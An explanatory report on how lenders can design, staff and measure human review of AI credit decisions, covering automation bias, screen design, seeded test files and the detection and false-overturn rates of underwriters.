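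One reason to review approvals as well as refusals is that a wrong approval is harder to reverse. The bank can still lend to a refused applicant who complains, but a borrower with an unaffordable loan has usually spent the money and seldom complains. If underwriters review only refusals, they are checking for the errors that customers are most likely to report anyway.

Uncertainty is harder to use. The simplest measure is how close a score is to the cut-off. If the cut-off is 8%, an applicant at 7.5% goes to a person and one at 4% doesn't. The electrician scored 4%, and the score alone would not have shown that it was based on a faulty income figure. The lender therefore also needs a rule for referring applicants whose evidence conflicts. It could reuse the comparison from its alarms and refer anyone whose calculated income is at least 20% above their stated income, which is normally about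 40 people a day. If the electrician had written £2,600 on her form, the calculated £3,500 would have been 35% higher, enough for her to be referred.

Such rules catch only the faults that somebody anticipated. Underwriters may find others by reviewing a small random sample of the remaining applications.

### The time for each case

The invented lender has 20 underwriters. The shutdown estimates assumed that all of them would assess files for ten hours, which a lender might manage in an emergency. On an ordinary day, each has about seven hours for reviewing, which gives a total of 20 × 7 × 60 = 8,400 minutes. A full assessment takes 20 minutes.

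| What the lender sends to staff | Cases a day | Minutes for each |
|---|---|---|
| Every application | 2,000 | 4.2 |
| Referred applications only | 600 | 14 |
| As many as staff can assess fully | 420 | 20 |
| A mixture of full assessments and income checks | 270 full, 300 income checks | 20 and 8, with 600 minutes in reserve |

Reading the bank statements alone takes about eight minutes. A lender that has this number of staff review every application leaves them too little time to read the statements. It would need 96 underwriters to assess all 2,000 applications fully.

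Fourteen minutes is more misleading because it looks like enough. An underwriter could read the statements and have six minutes left for everything else, but she would have to leave something out, and the lender doesn't control what. The lender would need 29 underwriters to assess all 600 referred cases fully.

The mixture in the last row avoids this by making the shorter review a different task. An underwriter doing an income check only checks whether the recorded income matches the statements, and she has the eight minutes this takes. She isn't looking for anything else, but a narrow check that staff have time to do is probably more useful than a broad one they don't have time for.

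A fault can also raise the number of referrals. If 900 cases arrive on a day planned for 570, the lender should let the extra cases wait or openly narrow the selection, rather than shorten each review. It should also investigate why the number rose.

### An answer before the score

Designers have borrowed "cognitive forcing" from medicine and aviation, where checklists and compulsory pauses interrupt quick, habitual judgements. In its strictest form, the system hides the model's recommendation until the reviewer has committed to her own answer, so that her answer is not anchored on the model's score.

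Forcing functions have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) briefly reviews older experiments in which they reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did when people made one-off decisions. But in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias, particularly among participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Risk judgements about individuals resemble underwriting more than most laboratory tasks do, so a bank should take that failure seriously.

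*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a small experiment in which people committed to an answer and rated their confidence in it from one to five before seeing the AI's prediction. In the 206 cases, from 27 people, where the AI disagreed, each extra point of confidence went with about 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer, after allowing for whether the person or the AI was right. The evidence is tentative because the sample was small and the analysis wasn't planned in advance. The same tendency would also make an underwriter who is confident but wrong less likely to correct her answer.

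That danger is greater if the lender asks her to estimate the risk before she sees the model's estimate, because this encourages her to defend a figure that is usually worse than the model's. The lender could instead ask her to read the statements and enter the income she finds there before the screen shows the model's income figure. For the electrician, she enters £2,600, the system compares it with the model's £3,500, and it holds the file until someone explains the difference. She only has to believe that she can tell wages from savings, not that she judges credit better than the model.

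This design is an inference from the experiments, and a lender should test it before relying on it. The lender should also prevent underwriters from changing their figures after seeing the model's, or some will match the model to save themselves trouble.

### Explanations, and reasons on both sides

Many banks' first idea for improving a sign-off is to explain the model's recommendation. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people who judged used-car prices. An AI advised them based on photographs and technical specifications, and it was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw written explanations. Some also saw the separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, while the rest saw only the combined advice.

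An alternative called evaluative AI presents the evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of a skin-disease tool that does this for several plausible conditions, including melanoma. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with an ordinary recommendation and explanation. Members of the public in Germany had to identify which law an illegal social media post had broken. Each of the 300 participants who had AI help received correct help with one post and misleading help with another.

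| Change to the screen | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adding written explanations (Mishra and colleagues) | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Adding separate verdicts (Mishra and colleagues) | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |
| Giving reasons for and against instead of one recommendation (Sekwenz and colleagues) | 86.7% → 82.0% | 46.0% → 74.0% |

Chance could explain two of these changes: the small fall in errors caught with explanations, and the fall from 86.7% to 82.0%.

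Explanations made people more willing to follow the AI but didn't help them notice when it was wrong. Showing the separate verdicts made people worse at catching errors when the two agreed. People who could see the agreement corrected only 25% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for those who couldn't. Both verdicts came from the same underlying model, and the AI was right equally often whether they agreed or not, so their agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct. Seeing the verdicts disagree didn't change what people did.

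A credit screen could easily have the same flaw. Suppose it shows a green default score beside a green affordability score. Both depend on the £3,500 income figure, so the same faulty feed turns both green, and the underwriter sees what looks like independent confirmation.

The separate verdicts also raised overall accuracy by 2.2 points, although the gain could be due to chance. When an AI is right three times in four, people who follow it more will be more accurate on average, even if they catch fewer of its errors. A bank that judged a new screen by overall accuracy might therefore adopt one that makes its reviewers worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

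Reasons on both sides produced a much larger improvement when the AI was wrong, even though the researchers gave the wrong answer the stronger arguments. The gain was smallest for errors far off the subject, which people noticed with either design. Participants took longer, with a median of 236 seconds against 204 when the AI was right, and they didn't write better justifications.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often the model is wrong. If the loss of 4.7 points on correct advice is real and the model is wrong in a share *x* of cases, the two designs break even when 28*x* = 4.7(1 − *x*), or at about 14%. When the model is wrong 5% of the time, the single recommendation does better, with 84.7% correct against 81.6%. At 20%, giving reasons on both sides does better, with 80.4% against 78.6%. These figures treat every error as equally harmful and come from lay people doing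 a different task, so the 14% is only illustrative. But it suggests saving the two-sided screen for files the lender has picked because their evidence conflicts, where the model is wrong more often than usual.

### Pointing to the evidence

Some explanations do help people catch errors. *AI Watchdog* cites five earlier experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than working out the answer independently. If the AI gives a paragraph on why the electrician can afford her loan, an underwriter still has to go through the statements to find out if it is true. A link that opens the statement at the page with the £900 transfers would save the underwriter that search.

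Newer studies from other fields mostly agree. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, written reasoning made people rely more on wrong suggestions, while highlighting parts of the material had no notable effect. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI partners, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between human and AI answers by 12%. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying more. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may prefer to look at evidence.

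Links and highlights direct the reviewer to what the system flagged as relevant. This can help her avoid following bad advice, but it can also make her more likely to miss something relevant that the system didn't flag. For the income check, the lender should show her the whole statement and let her find the wages herself.

### Confidence scores and pauses

Some older evidence supports the confidence scores that the RBI's draft suggested. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2020 medical study in which AI with confidence scores improved diagnoses more than AI without them. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but made no better decisions. People struggled with the same cases as the AI, so when it was unsure and they fell back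 on their own judgement, they did no better. Hedged wording made people less likely to accept the AI's answers, but no more accurate. In *AI, Take the Wheel*'s own study, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched.

Confidence scores seem more useful for choosing which cases to review than for persuading reviewers. A lender can use them to send low-confidence files to underwriters who can ask for a tax return or ring the applicant. The underwriters do not need to see the score, and showing it adds a risk, because a model can assign high confidence even when it has the applicant's income wrong. Hiding the score until the underwriter has recorded her findings would avoid most of that risk.

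A pause prompt is a milder forcing function, which asks the reviewer to do something before continuing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviews earlier research in which prompts to consider why a suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. But people often found the most effective interventions frustrating or cumbersome, and too much disruption can make their work worse.

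Frustration matters more in a bank than in an experiment, because an underwriter sees the same prompt every day. If she has to explain 20 times a day why the model might be wrong, she will soon start pasting in the same sentence. A prompt that appears on two files a day and names a specific conflict is more likely to make her look. For example, "The income on the form is £900 lower than the income used in the score" gives her something to investigate, unlike "Have you considered all the evidence?"

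### Training, targets and authority

A course on automation bias is unlikely to do much alone, because general training and warnings achieved little in earlier studies. Expertise in the work seems to help modestly. In *AI Knows Best?*, tutors who saw only the AI's label followed it on 66% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 76% for people recruited online. Training should therefore concentrate on how this particular model goes wrong, using old files in which it did. For example, underwriters could review three files in which the model counted savings as earnings, so that they learn to look for that error.

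An underwriter also needs permission to say she doesn't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), with no money at stake, people withheld judgement 35% of the time without AI advice and only 1% of the time with it. When a correct answer was worth money, the 1% rose to 7%, and people asked for the AI's advice much less often. Incentives therefore helped, but people were still far less cautious than they were without the AI. An underwriter's screen should have a button for "I need more evidence" beside "approve" and "decline", and a file she sends back for a tax return should count as completed work.

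Time targets can undo all of this. Seven hours allow 21 full assessments, so underwriters given a target of 30 have to skip part of the work. The target also has to allow extra time for disagreement. If underwriters overturn 30 recommendations a day and each override adds ten minutes of paperwork, that takes 300 minutes, half of the 600 in reserve.

The lender could also make agreeing with the AI take about as much effort as overriding it. It could ask the underwriter for the same short record either way: the income she found, the document she took it from, and her decision. Agreeing would then take more than one click, and overriding would take little extra work. Senior approval for an override may still be sensible, but it should come within minutes, without the underwriter having to chase it.

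A bonus for approving files quickly encourages a reviewer to follow the model, while a bonus for overrides encourages her to invent objections. Rewarding accuracy is better in principle, but loan outcomes come late and depend partly on luck. The lender can give faster feedback by rechecking a few of her files or by giving her test files with known errors.

Kandikatla and Radeljić also cite a warning about the "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for the failure of an opaque system they had little control over. A lender creates one when it gives an underwriter 4.2 minutes per file and then disciplines her for missing the savings transfers. Such blame also discourages her from reporting her own near misses, which the lender needs to know about.

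### A second reviewer

The lender may want two people to agree on the largest loans and on decisions it can't easily reverse. The 600 minutes in reserve would allow a second assessment of 30 cases a day if none of that time went to override paperwork, or of 15 cases if half of it did.

A second reviewer adds more when she judges independently of the first. Suppose each underwriter misses 40% of the model's errors. If they miss them independently, both will miss only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. But if both start from the same favourable score, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the share missed by both could be close to 40%. Showing the second reviewer her colleague's approval makes this worse, because she then has both a score and a decision to agree with. The lender should give her the documents without the score or the first decision, and compare the two reviewers' decisions afterwards. If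 they disagree, a senior underwriter can look at the point in dispute instead of reading the whole file again.

Some errors are so large that the system should block them even if two careful people approve them.

### How Citigroup's confirmation screen failed

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading company meant to sell shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, creating an order worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the incident. No AI was involved and the first mistake was human, but the case shows how little protection a confirmation screen can give.

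The trader did check the order. One field on the screen should have shown the order's value, but its price feed was down, so the system multiplied the quantity by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Like the two green scores on a credit screen, the number looked like confirmation but came from the same faulty entry. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader didn't look at them.

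A pop-up then listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18, so the trader would have had to scroll through about 40 screens to read them all. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest were soft blocks. The system had a soft block on orders with a total value above $100 million, but that day it showed only a message that the system couldn't find the value because it lacked market data. The trader had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and clicked the first without scrolling down.

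The hard blocks removed $248 billion of the order. A final confirmation box then showed the trader the remaining $196 billion or so, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader clicked "OK" even though the number on the screen was right this time.

Citigroup's systems suspended much of the order, but $1.4 billion of shares had been sold by the time the trader noticed and cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after placing the order. The company lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

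The PRA found that traders could easily "click through" such pop-ups, and the FCA wrote that good ones help traders "pause, reflect and appropriately review" an order. Better wording might have helped, but both regulators gave most weight to the lack of a hard block on an order's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. The FCA concluded that this block would have cancelled the entire order. Citigroup added it in London 11 days after the incident.

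A lender can apply several of these findings to its sign-off. If repayments exceed 35% of the income the underwriter has verified, the system should send the file to a senior colleague instead of asking the underwriter to confirm a warning. If a check can't run because data is missing, the file should stop, as it would if the check had failed. When several warnings appear at once, the most serious should come first and require its own answer. Even then, the lender should count how often staff dismiss each warning. If they dismiss one 99 times in 100, they are probably doing so out of habit, and the lender should tighten or remove it.

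### Keeping overrides honest

A sign-off that encourages people to disagree with the model also gives them more room to be arbitrary. On 10 July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a case that shows this danger (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The lender, Earnest Operations, used AI models to recommend whether to lend and at what rate. It denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

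According to the office's settlement, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's written policies required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the model. In practice, until 2018, underwriters could override the model on approval and price. They had no written policy on how to make exceptions and no established way to record them. A five-page appendix listed factors to consider but did not explain how to balance them. For example, an underwriter could offer someone with a job at a top law firm better terms than the score justified. Some applicants in similar financial circumstances received different outcomes, and staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

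Under its settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest may still let underwriters use their discretion, but it must train them in fair lending law, check their decisions every year, control overrides of scores and prices, and keep records of each decision for at least four years. It must also let anyone at the company report concerns about algorithmic bias without repercussions.

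The settlement's definition of "judgmental underwriting" excludes reviews that only verify income, identity or documents. A lender could usefully make the same distinction in its own overrides. Changing the electrician's income to £2,600 is a factual correction that anyone can check against her statements. Approving an applicant because her career looks promising is a judgement, which leaves much more room for favouritism. The lender should let underwriters make as many factual corrections as the evidence supports. It can limit judgements, for example by requiring a second person when an underwriter changes a decision on a loan above £10,000, or by capping how far an underwriter can move the price.

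Reason codes, a short menu of grounds for an override, make such limits easier to enforce and let the lender count how many corrections come from the same data feed. But an incomplete menu produces false records. The Attorney General's Office alleges that Earnest's menu for refusals lacked some of the educational factors that its models used, so employees who couldn't find the real reason chose another one, and applicants received inaccurate explanations. It also alleges that in other cases employees had to work out why the model had refused someone without knowing how it had reached that result. A menu therefore needs an "other" option with space to write, and a manager to read those entries and add recurring reasons.

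To check for unequal treatment, the lender can compare how often underwriters overturn the model for different groups, separately for approvals, refusals and prices. Suppose the model refuses 100 men and 100 women in a month, and underwriters then approve 12 of the men and six of the women. The gap of six percentage points is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could well be chance. If the rates are the same after 1,000 refusals in each group, the gap is nearly five standard errors and the lender needs an explanation. There may be an innocent one, such as more men having sent in missing payslips. But if underwriters mostly relied on their own judgement, with no new evidence in the files, an innocent explanation is much less likely.

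Rates alone would miss some unfairness, because the lender may be referring one group to underwriters more often. The lender can also give several underwriters copies of the same file with only the name and sex changed. The Attorney General's Office alleges that Earnest did not test individual decisions in its human underwriting for fairness.

Arbitrary overrides can carry over into the next model. The office also alleges that Earnest designed a later model, at least in part, to replicate its earlier lending decisions, including those shaped by underwriters' discretion. Before training a model on past decisions, a lender should remove the overrides that nobody can explain.

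## Measuring whether human review works

A lender that has redesigned its sign-off still has to test whether review by its own underwriters leads to fewer wrong decisions than the model would make alone. Research done elsewhere can't answer this. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the findings on human oversight as mixed, and in the lending experiments human judgement sometimes helped and sometimes did harm.

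### When review reduces errors

Let *e* be the model's error rate in the cases that reviewers check. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The false overturn rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that they change.

In 1,000 outputs, the model is wrong 1,000 × *e* times, and reviewers repair a share *d* of those. It is right 1,000 × (1 − *e*) times, and they spoil a share *f* of those. Review therefore reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

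*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose the model is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers wrongly change 2% of its correct outputs. Of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong and 950 are right, so reviewers make 19 correct outputs wrong. If they catch and fix 30% of the model's errors, they correct 15, and the lender ends up with four more wrong decisions than it would without review. If they catch 60%, they correct 30, and the lender has 11 fewer. Reviewers must catch more than 38% of the errors (19 of 50) to reduce the total number of wrong decisions.

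The break-even point depends heavily on the model's error rate. If the model is wrong only 1% of the time, a reviewer who catches every error in 1,000 decisions still corrects only ten and overturns about 20 that were right. If a broken data feed makes the model wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer needs to catch only 8% of the errors to break even. This is another reason to send underwriters the files with conflicting evidence. The lender should use the error rate for those files in the formula, because the rate for all applications would make its reviewers look worse than they are.

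*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person searches for cues that something is wrong. Psychologists who study such tasks distinguish between how well people can tell a real problem from a harmless oddity and how readily they raise the alarm. A manager who tells underwriters to be more suspicious probably only makes them raise the alarm more readily. Suppose they review 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and the instruction raises their detection rate from 30% to 46% but doubles their false overturn rate to 4%. They now repair 23 decisions and spoil 38, whereas before they repaired 15 and spoiled 19, so the extra suspicion has increased the number of wrong decisions. Better evidence, such as bank statements, could raise the detection rate without causing more false overturns.

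The formula assumes that a decision has two possible answers. An underwriter setting a credit limit can replace one wrong figure with another, and the lender shouldn't count that as a repair.

### When some errors cost more than others

A wrong approval and a wrong refusal rarely do equal harm. If an uncorrected model error costs *a* and a correct decision wrongly overturned costs *b*, review is worthwhile when *e* × *d* × *a* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f* × *b*, where *e* is the model's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *f* is the share of its correct decisions that they overturn.

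Suppose the model's errors are all unaffordable loans that cost the lender £3,000 each, and the underwriters' mistakes are all refusals of good borrowers that cost £600 each in lost profit. At a detection rate of 30%, the 15 repairs save £45,000 and the 19 mistakes cost £11,400. Reviewing 1,000 files at £10 each costs £10,000, so the lender gains £23,600 even though the review increases the number of wrong decisions. If the model's errors cost £600 each and the underwriters' mistakes cost £3,000, the 15 repairs save £9,000, the 19 mistakes cost £57,000, and the review would lose money at any detection rate.

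These are only the lender's costs. A good borrower who has to take a worse loan elsewhere may lose far more than £600, so the lender should repeat the calculation with an estimate of the harm to customers. It should also choose the weights before it sees the results, because a lender with enough freedom to adjust them afterwards can make almost any review look worthwhile.

### Why the override rate misleads

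The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is the easiest figure to collect. It counts changes that correct wrong outputs together with changes to outputs that were already right. Each row of this table covers 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong.

| Detection rate | False overturn rate | Repairs | Mistakes | Overrides | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
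| 4% | 3.4% | 2 | 32 | 34 | 80 |
| 30% | 2% | 15 | 19 | 34 | 54 |
| 68% | 0% | 34 | 0 | 34 | 16 |

Three of these teams have the same override rate, 3.4%, but one removes two-thirds of the errors and another does more damage than a team that approves everything.

A target for overrides would do more harm than good. Underwriters who had to change 3% of outputs could meet the target by picking 30 of every 1,000 files at random, which on average would correct one or two wrong decisions and reverse 28 or 29 right ones.

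A rising rate can still be a warning about the model, as the older American guidance noted. Hindustan Times' *AI lending trap* points out that growing disagreement between experienced underwriters and a model can reveal a weakening model before borrowers start to default.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test file with a model output known to be wrong, placed among real work. The lender could take a closed loan file in which the applicant's true income is known, change the identifying details, and raise the model's income figure as the faulty transaction feed would. The bank statements keep their original amounts, so a careful underwriter can find the error. The lender also needs test files with correct outputs to measure the false overturn rate, because seeded errors measure only the detection rate.

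Researchers have used planted errors to test AI systems that review documents. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used 60 copies of scientific papers in each of two fields, 45 with errors and 15 without, so it could count false alarms as well as catches. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system could have scored well by objecting to everything. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information from the paper. An underwriter might likewise notice an altered payslip but overlook a missing one, so a lender should include both kinds of error in its tests.

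Where a reviewer looks may matter more than how well she judges what she finds. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts about company accounts, each containing one wrong figure, against the original statements. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line and all of them when it could look up nine. According to the paper, this is not direct evidence about people, but a lender can easily check whether the same is true of its underwriters by recording which documents they open in each test file.

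The lender also has to decide what counts as catching the error. An underwriter who declines the test applicant because his business is new makes the right decision without finding the false income, and she would probably approve the next applicant with the same problem. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, three AI judges split two to one on 6.5% of their rulings about whether a review had found a planted error. A lender can avoid most such disagreements by having underwriters enter the income they found.

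### A test with 60 seeded errors

Suppose the lender seeds one wrong file each working day for 12 weeks, and its underwriters catch 24 of the 60. That is 40%, just above the break-even point of 38%, so a manager might want to report that review works.

The test is too small to support that. The 95% interval, the range of true detection rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 29% to 53%. The underwriters would be adding errors at the low end of that range and removing them at the high end, so the lender can't tell from this test which they are doing. If they had caught 36 of the 60, the interval would have been 47% to 71%, entirely above break-even. Sixty files are enough to recognise very good or very bad reviewing, but the lender would need about 2,300 to tell a 40% detection rate from 38%.

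Uncertainty about the false overturn rate matters even more. Suppose the lender also includes 300 test files with correct outputs, and underwriters wrongly change six. The estimated rate is 2%, with an interval of 0.9% to 4.3%. The model produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so the break-even detection rate is 19 times the false overturn rate and could be between 17% and 82%.

The total of 24 can also hide large differences between kinds of error. Perhaps the underwriters caught 18 of 20 files that included another person's default, five of 20 that counted savings as earnings, and one of 20 that lacked a payslip. The lender would then know that it needs an automatic check for missing documents. A different mix of test files would have produced a different total, so the mix should reflect the faults the lender has already found. Litvak likewise doesn't know how closely the planted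 errors resemble the errors in real papers.

With 20 underwriters, each of them sees only three of the seeded errors on average. Nobody should rank staff on three files.

### Fairness to staff and safety for customers

Seeding means deceiving staff about particular files. A lender can make this more acceptable by telling staff beforehand that it runs tests, roughly how often, and what it will do with the results. Within a few days of a test, it should show each underwriter what she missed. If it disciplines underwriters for single misses, they will concentrate on spotting the tests.

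Underwriters may still recognise the test files. An invented applicant, for example, may have a phone number nobody answers and no earlier letters on file. Underwriters who notice this will read the file with unusual care, and the detection rate will look too high. Before starting, the lender can mix ten test files with ten real ones and ask an experienced underwriter to pick out the tests. If she does much better than guessing, the test files need more work. During the test, the lender can compare review times. If underwriters typically spend 14 minutes on test files and six on similar real ones, they have probably learned to spot the tests.

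Frequent seeding also changes what it measures. One seeded error a day among 270 full assessments barely affects how often staff see an error, but twenty a day could keep them more alert than usual. That may be good for the lender's customers, but the results would no longer show how staff perform in an ordinary week.

Seeded errors should never go into a real customer's record. Each test file needs its own invented identity, and the systems that send letters, order credit searches and pay out loans should not act on that identity, whatever the underwriter decides. The lender can keep the list of test files where underwriters can't see it, and exclude the files from its alarms, its lending statistics and the data it uses to build the next model. Before the first real test, someone should approve a test file and confirm that nothing leaves the bank.

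Testing also leaves underwriters less time for real applicants. At 20 minutes each, the 360 files in this example take 120 of the about 8,400 hours the underwriters have for reviewing in those 12 weeks.

In Britain, the ICO's *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping exercises", which are similar to seeding. In these, a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. The wording is unclear, but the exercise seems to test whether reviewers stick to a sound judgement under pressure, rather than whether they notice an error. The ICO lists it as an option, so a bank can cite it to support testing staff, but not as approval of a particular test.

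### Reviewing real cases again

In a blind second review, another underwriter reviews the case without seeing the model's output or the first decision. This avoids the deception and uses errors that actually occur.

Suppose staff review 1,000 outputs, changing 34 and accepting 966. The lender rechecks all 34 changes and finds that 15 corrected an error and 19 made a correct output wrong. It also rechecks a random 300 of the accepted outputs and finds 11 errors, which suggests about 35 among all 966. The model therefore made about 50 errors, of which staff caught 15, or 30%. Staff also wrongly changed 19 of about 950 correct outputs, or 2%. If the lender had rechecked only the overrides, as a narrow reading of the RBI's draft might have allowed, it would have found none of the roughly 35 errors that staff missed.

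The detection rate is again uncertain, because eleven errors in 300 are consistent with 20 to 62 misses in total, which means a detection rate between 19% and 43%. The estimate of the false overturn rate gets more precise faster, because the lender can recheck every override. After 10,000 outputs, the interval for that rate would shrink to about 1.7% to 2.3%. This puts break-even between 33% and 43%, a much narrower range than the 300 test files gave.

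Second reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly object to 2% of the sound outputs that their colleagues accepted, they add about 19 false misses to the 35 real ones, and the detection rate appears to be 22% instead of 30%. Where the two reviewers disagree, a third person should decide, preferably with new evidence such as a tax return. When the first decision was wrong, the lender has to correct it for that customer as well as count it.

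Blind review can't reveal an error that both underwriters overlook. If neither knows that the transaction feed counts savings as earnings, both may accept £3,500 as the electrician's income. Seeded cases can expose that weakness because the lender knows the right answer in advance.

### Repayment, and the outcomes nobody sees

Repayment is a slow test of lending decisions. Hindustan Times warns that a lender may have issued a generation of loans before missed payments confirm that a model has weakened. The outcome of a single loan is also weak evidence of whether the decision was sound. Of 25 borrowers with a true 4% risk of default, one will default on average even if nobody made an error.

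A bigger difficulty is that refused applicants have no repayment record. Suppose underwriters approve 100 people the model would have refused, and refuse 100 it would have approved. Two years later, the lender can count the defaults in the first group. It made no loans to the second group, so it can't tell how many of those applicants would have defaulted.

Credit bureau records can supply some of the missing repayment data by showing how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. But those loans had different terms, and there is still no repayment data for applicants whom every lender refused.

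If the lender assigns files to underwriters at random, it can also compare strict underwriters with lenient ones. Suppose each half of the team receives 10,000 files. The stricter half approves 7,000, of which 210 default, and the more lenient half approves 8,000, of which 250 default. The extra 1,000 loans produced about 40 defaults, a default rate of 4%, give or take about four percentage points. If the lender accepts default risks of up to 8%, the stricter underwriters were probably refusing many applicants it wanted. The comparison assumes that the lenient half would have approved everyone the strict half approved.

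A lender would get the best evidence by approving a small random share of the borderline applicants its underwriters wanted to refuse. It should do this only with people who can clearly afford the repayments, since it would otherwise be harming customers to collect data.

Chen and colleagues took 18,490 loans approved at the Zhejiang lender in 2024 and compared the profit on each with an estimate of what it would have earned on the AI's terms. The officers' terms earned more on 57% of the loans, and average profit was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 on the AI's terms. The sample contains no refused applicants, so it can't show whether officers turned away good borrowers. The AI's profit is also hypothetical. On average the officers lent more than the AI recommended, at a lower interest rate, and the main estimate assumes that borrowers would have been about as likely to default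 on either set of terms.

In the same data, the officers' contribution was lower during the busiest hours by 0.23% of the loan amount, roughly the same size as their average gain of 0.21%. A lender should therefore break its results down by time of day, because a single figure for the year would hide a review process that helps at 2 p.m. but achieves little at 10.30 a.m.

The lender's performance measures may also have changed how officers worked. From July 2024 it judged them on default rates as well as on the number of loans they approved. Officers then lost less profit on borrowers from their own home towns. But a screen in the meeting room showed each officer's approval count, and those who had fallen behind their colleagues did worse than before. Other things may have changed at the lender in those months, so the new policy is only a likely cause.

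### What an examiner could ask for

*Human review* sets out the records the ICO expects organisations to keep, and bank examiners could reasonably ask for the same ones. These records include a log of overrides with reasons, the method and size of any sample, and the error rates the organisation will tolerate. The ICO also expects manageable caseloads, reports to senior management, and a way to reopen the decisions of a "rogue" reviewer. *Human review* doesn't say what detection rate is good enough, and the RBI declined to set a uniform standard for human oversight.

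| Record | What an examiner can work out from it |
|---|---|
| Each output, the reviewer's decision and the reason | Override rates by reviewer, product and score |
| Time on each file and the documents opened | Whether the reviewer could have read the evidence |
| Caseloads and targets for each shift | Whether staff had enough time |
| Seeded cases, including every miss | The detection rate for each kind of error |
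| Blind second reviews of changed and accepted outputs | False overturns and missed errors |
| Complaints and reopened decisions | Errors that customers found first |

Review time is the easiest of these measures to collect. An underwriter who signs a file after 40 seconds hasn't read the bank statements, but a long review time is much weaker evidence that she has, because she may have left the file open while she was at lunch.

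Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises early ICO advice that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Signs of token approval include unopened statements, the same sentence pasted into many files, and an override rate that stays the same when the evidence in a file conflicts with the score. A past fault is a particularly good check. If the bank knows its income data was wrong for a week in March, and its underwriters changed no more outputs that week than in any other, they probably weren't checking incomes.

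Average review times can hide cursory review of one group of cases. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which is about recruitment, describes a manager who reads the applications that a tool marks green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. A lender could have the same problem with low scores. If underwriters see equal numbers of likely approvals and likely refusals, and spend 12 minutes on each likely approval but 20 seconds on each likely refusal, the average of about six minutes looks adequate.

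An examiner should be careful when a small sample contains no errors. If 35 of the 966 accepted outputs were wrong, a random sample of 50 would still miss all of them about one time in six.

According to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, the ICO's draft guidance requires a person to assess each case for the decision to count as human, and doesn't accept ad hoc spot checks as a substitute. A British lender that reviews one loan decision in 20 can use the results to improve its process, but even if those results are good, the other 19 decisions are still automated and need the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

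### The lack of published figures

A limited search found no bank or supervisor that publishes detection rates, false overturn rates or even override rates for staff who review credit models. The ECB reported in November 2025 that the banks in its sample had human oversight of high-risk decisions and real-time fraud alerts, so that someone could intervene when necessary. This is the banks' own description, and it does not show how many errors the reviewers catch.

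Banks have understandable reasons not to publish how often their reviewers catch errors. A low detection rate could help a customer's lawyer, and details of which errors staff miss could help a fraudster. A banking supervisor could avoid both problems by collecting the rates and publishing an anonymous range.

In The Business Times, Pan argues that no single formula can show whether a human checkpoint works, and that the industry needs evidence of where people catch material problems and where they only add delay. He adds that a bank may need a checkpoint for accountability even if staff rarely intervene. The inequality above doesn't cover delay or accountability, so he is right that it can't be the whole assessment. But a bank that says its reviewers reduce errors should be able to produce its estimates of *e*, *d* and *f*.
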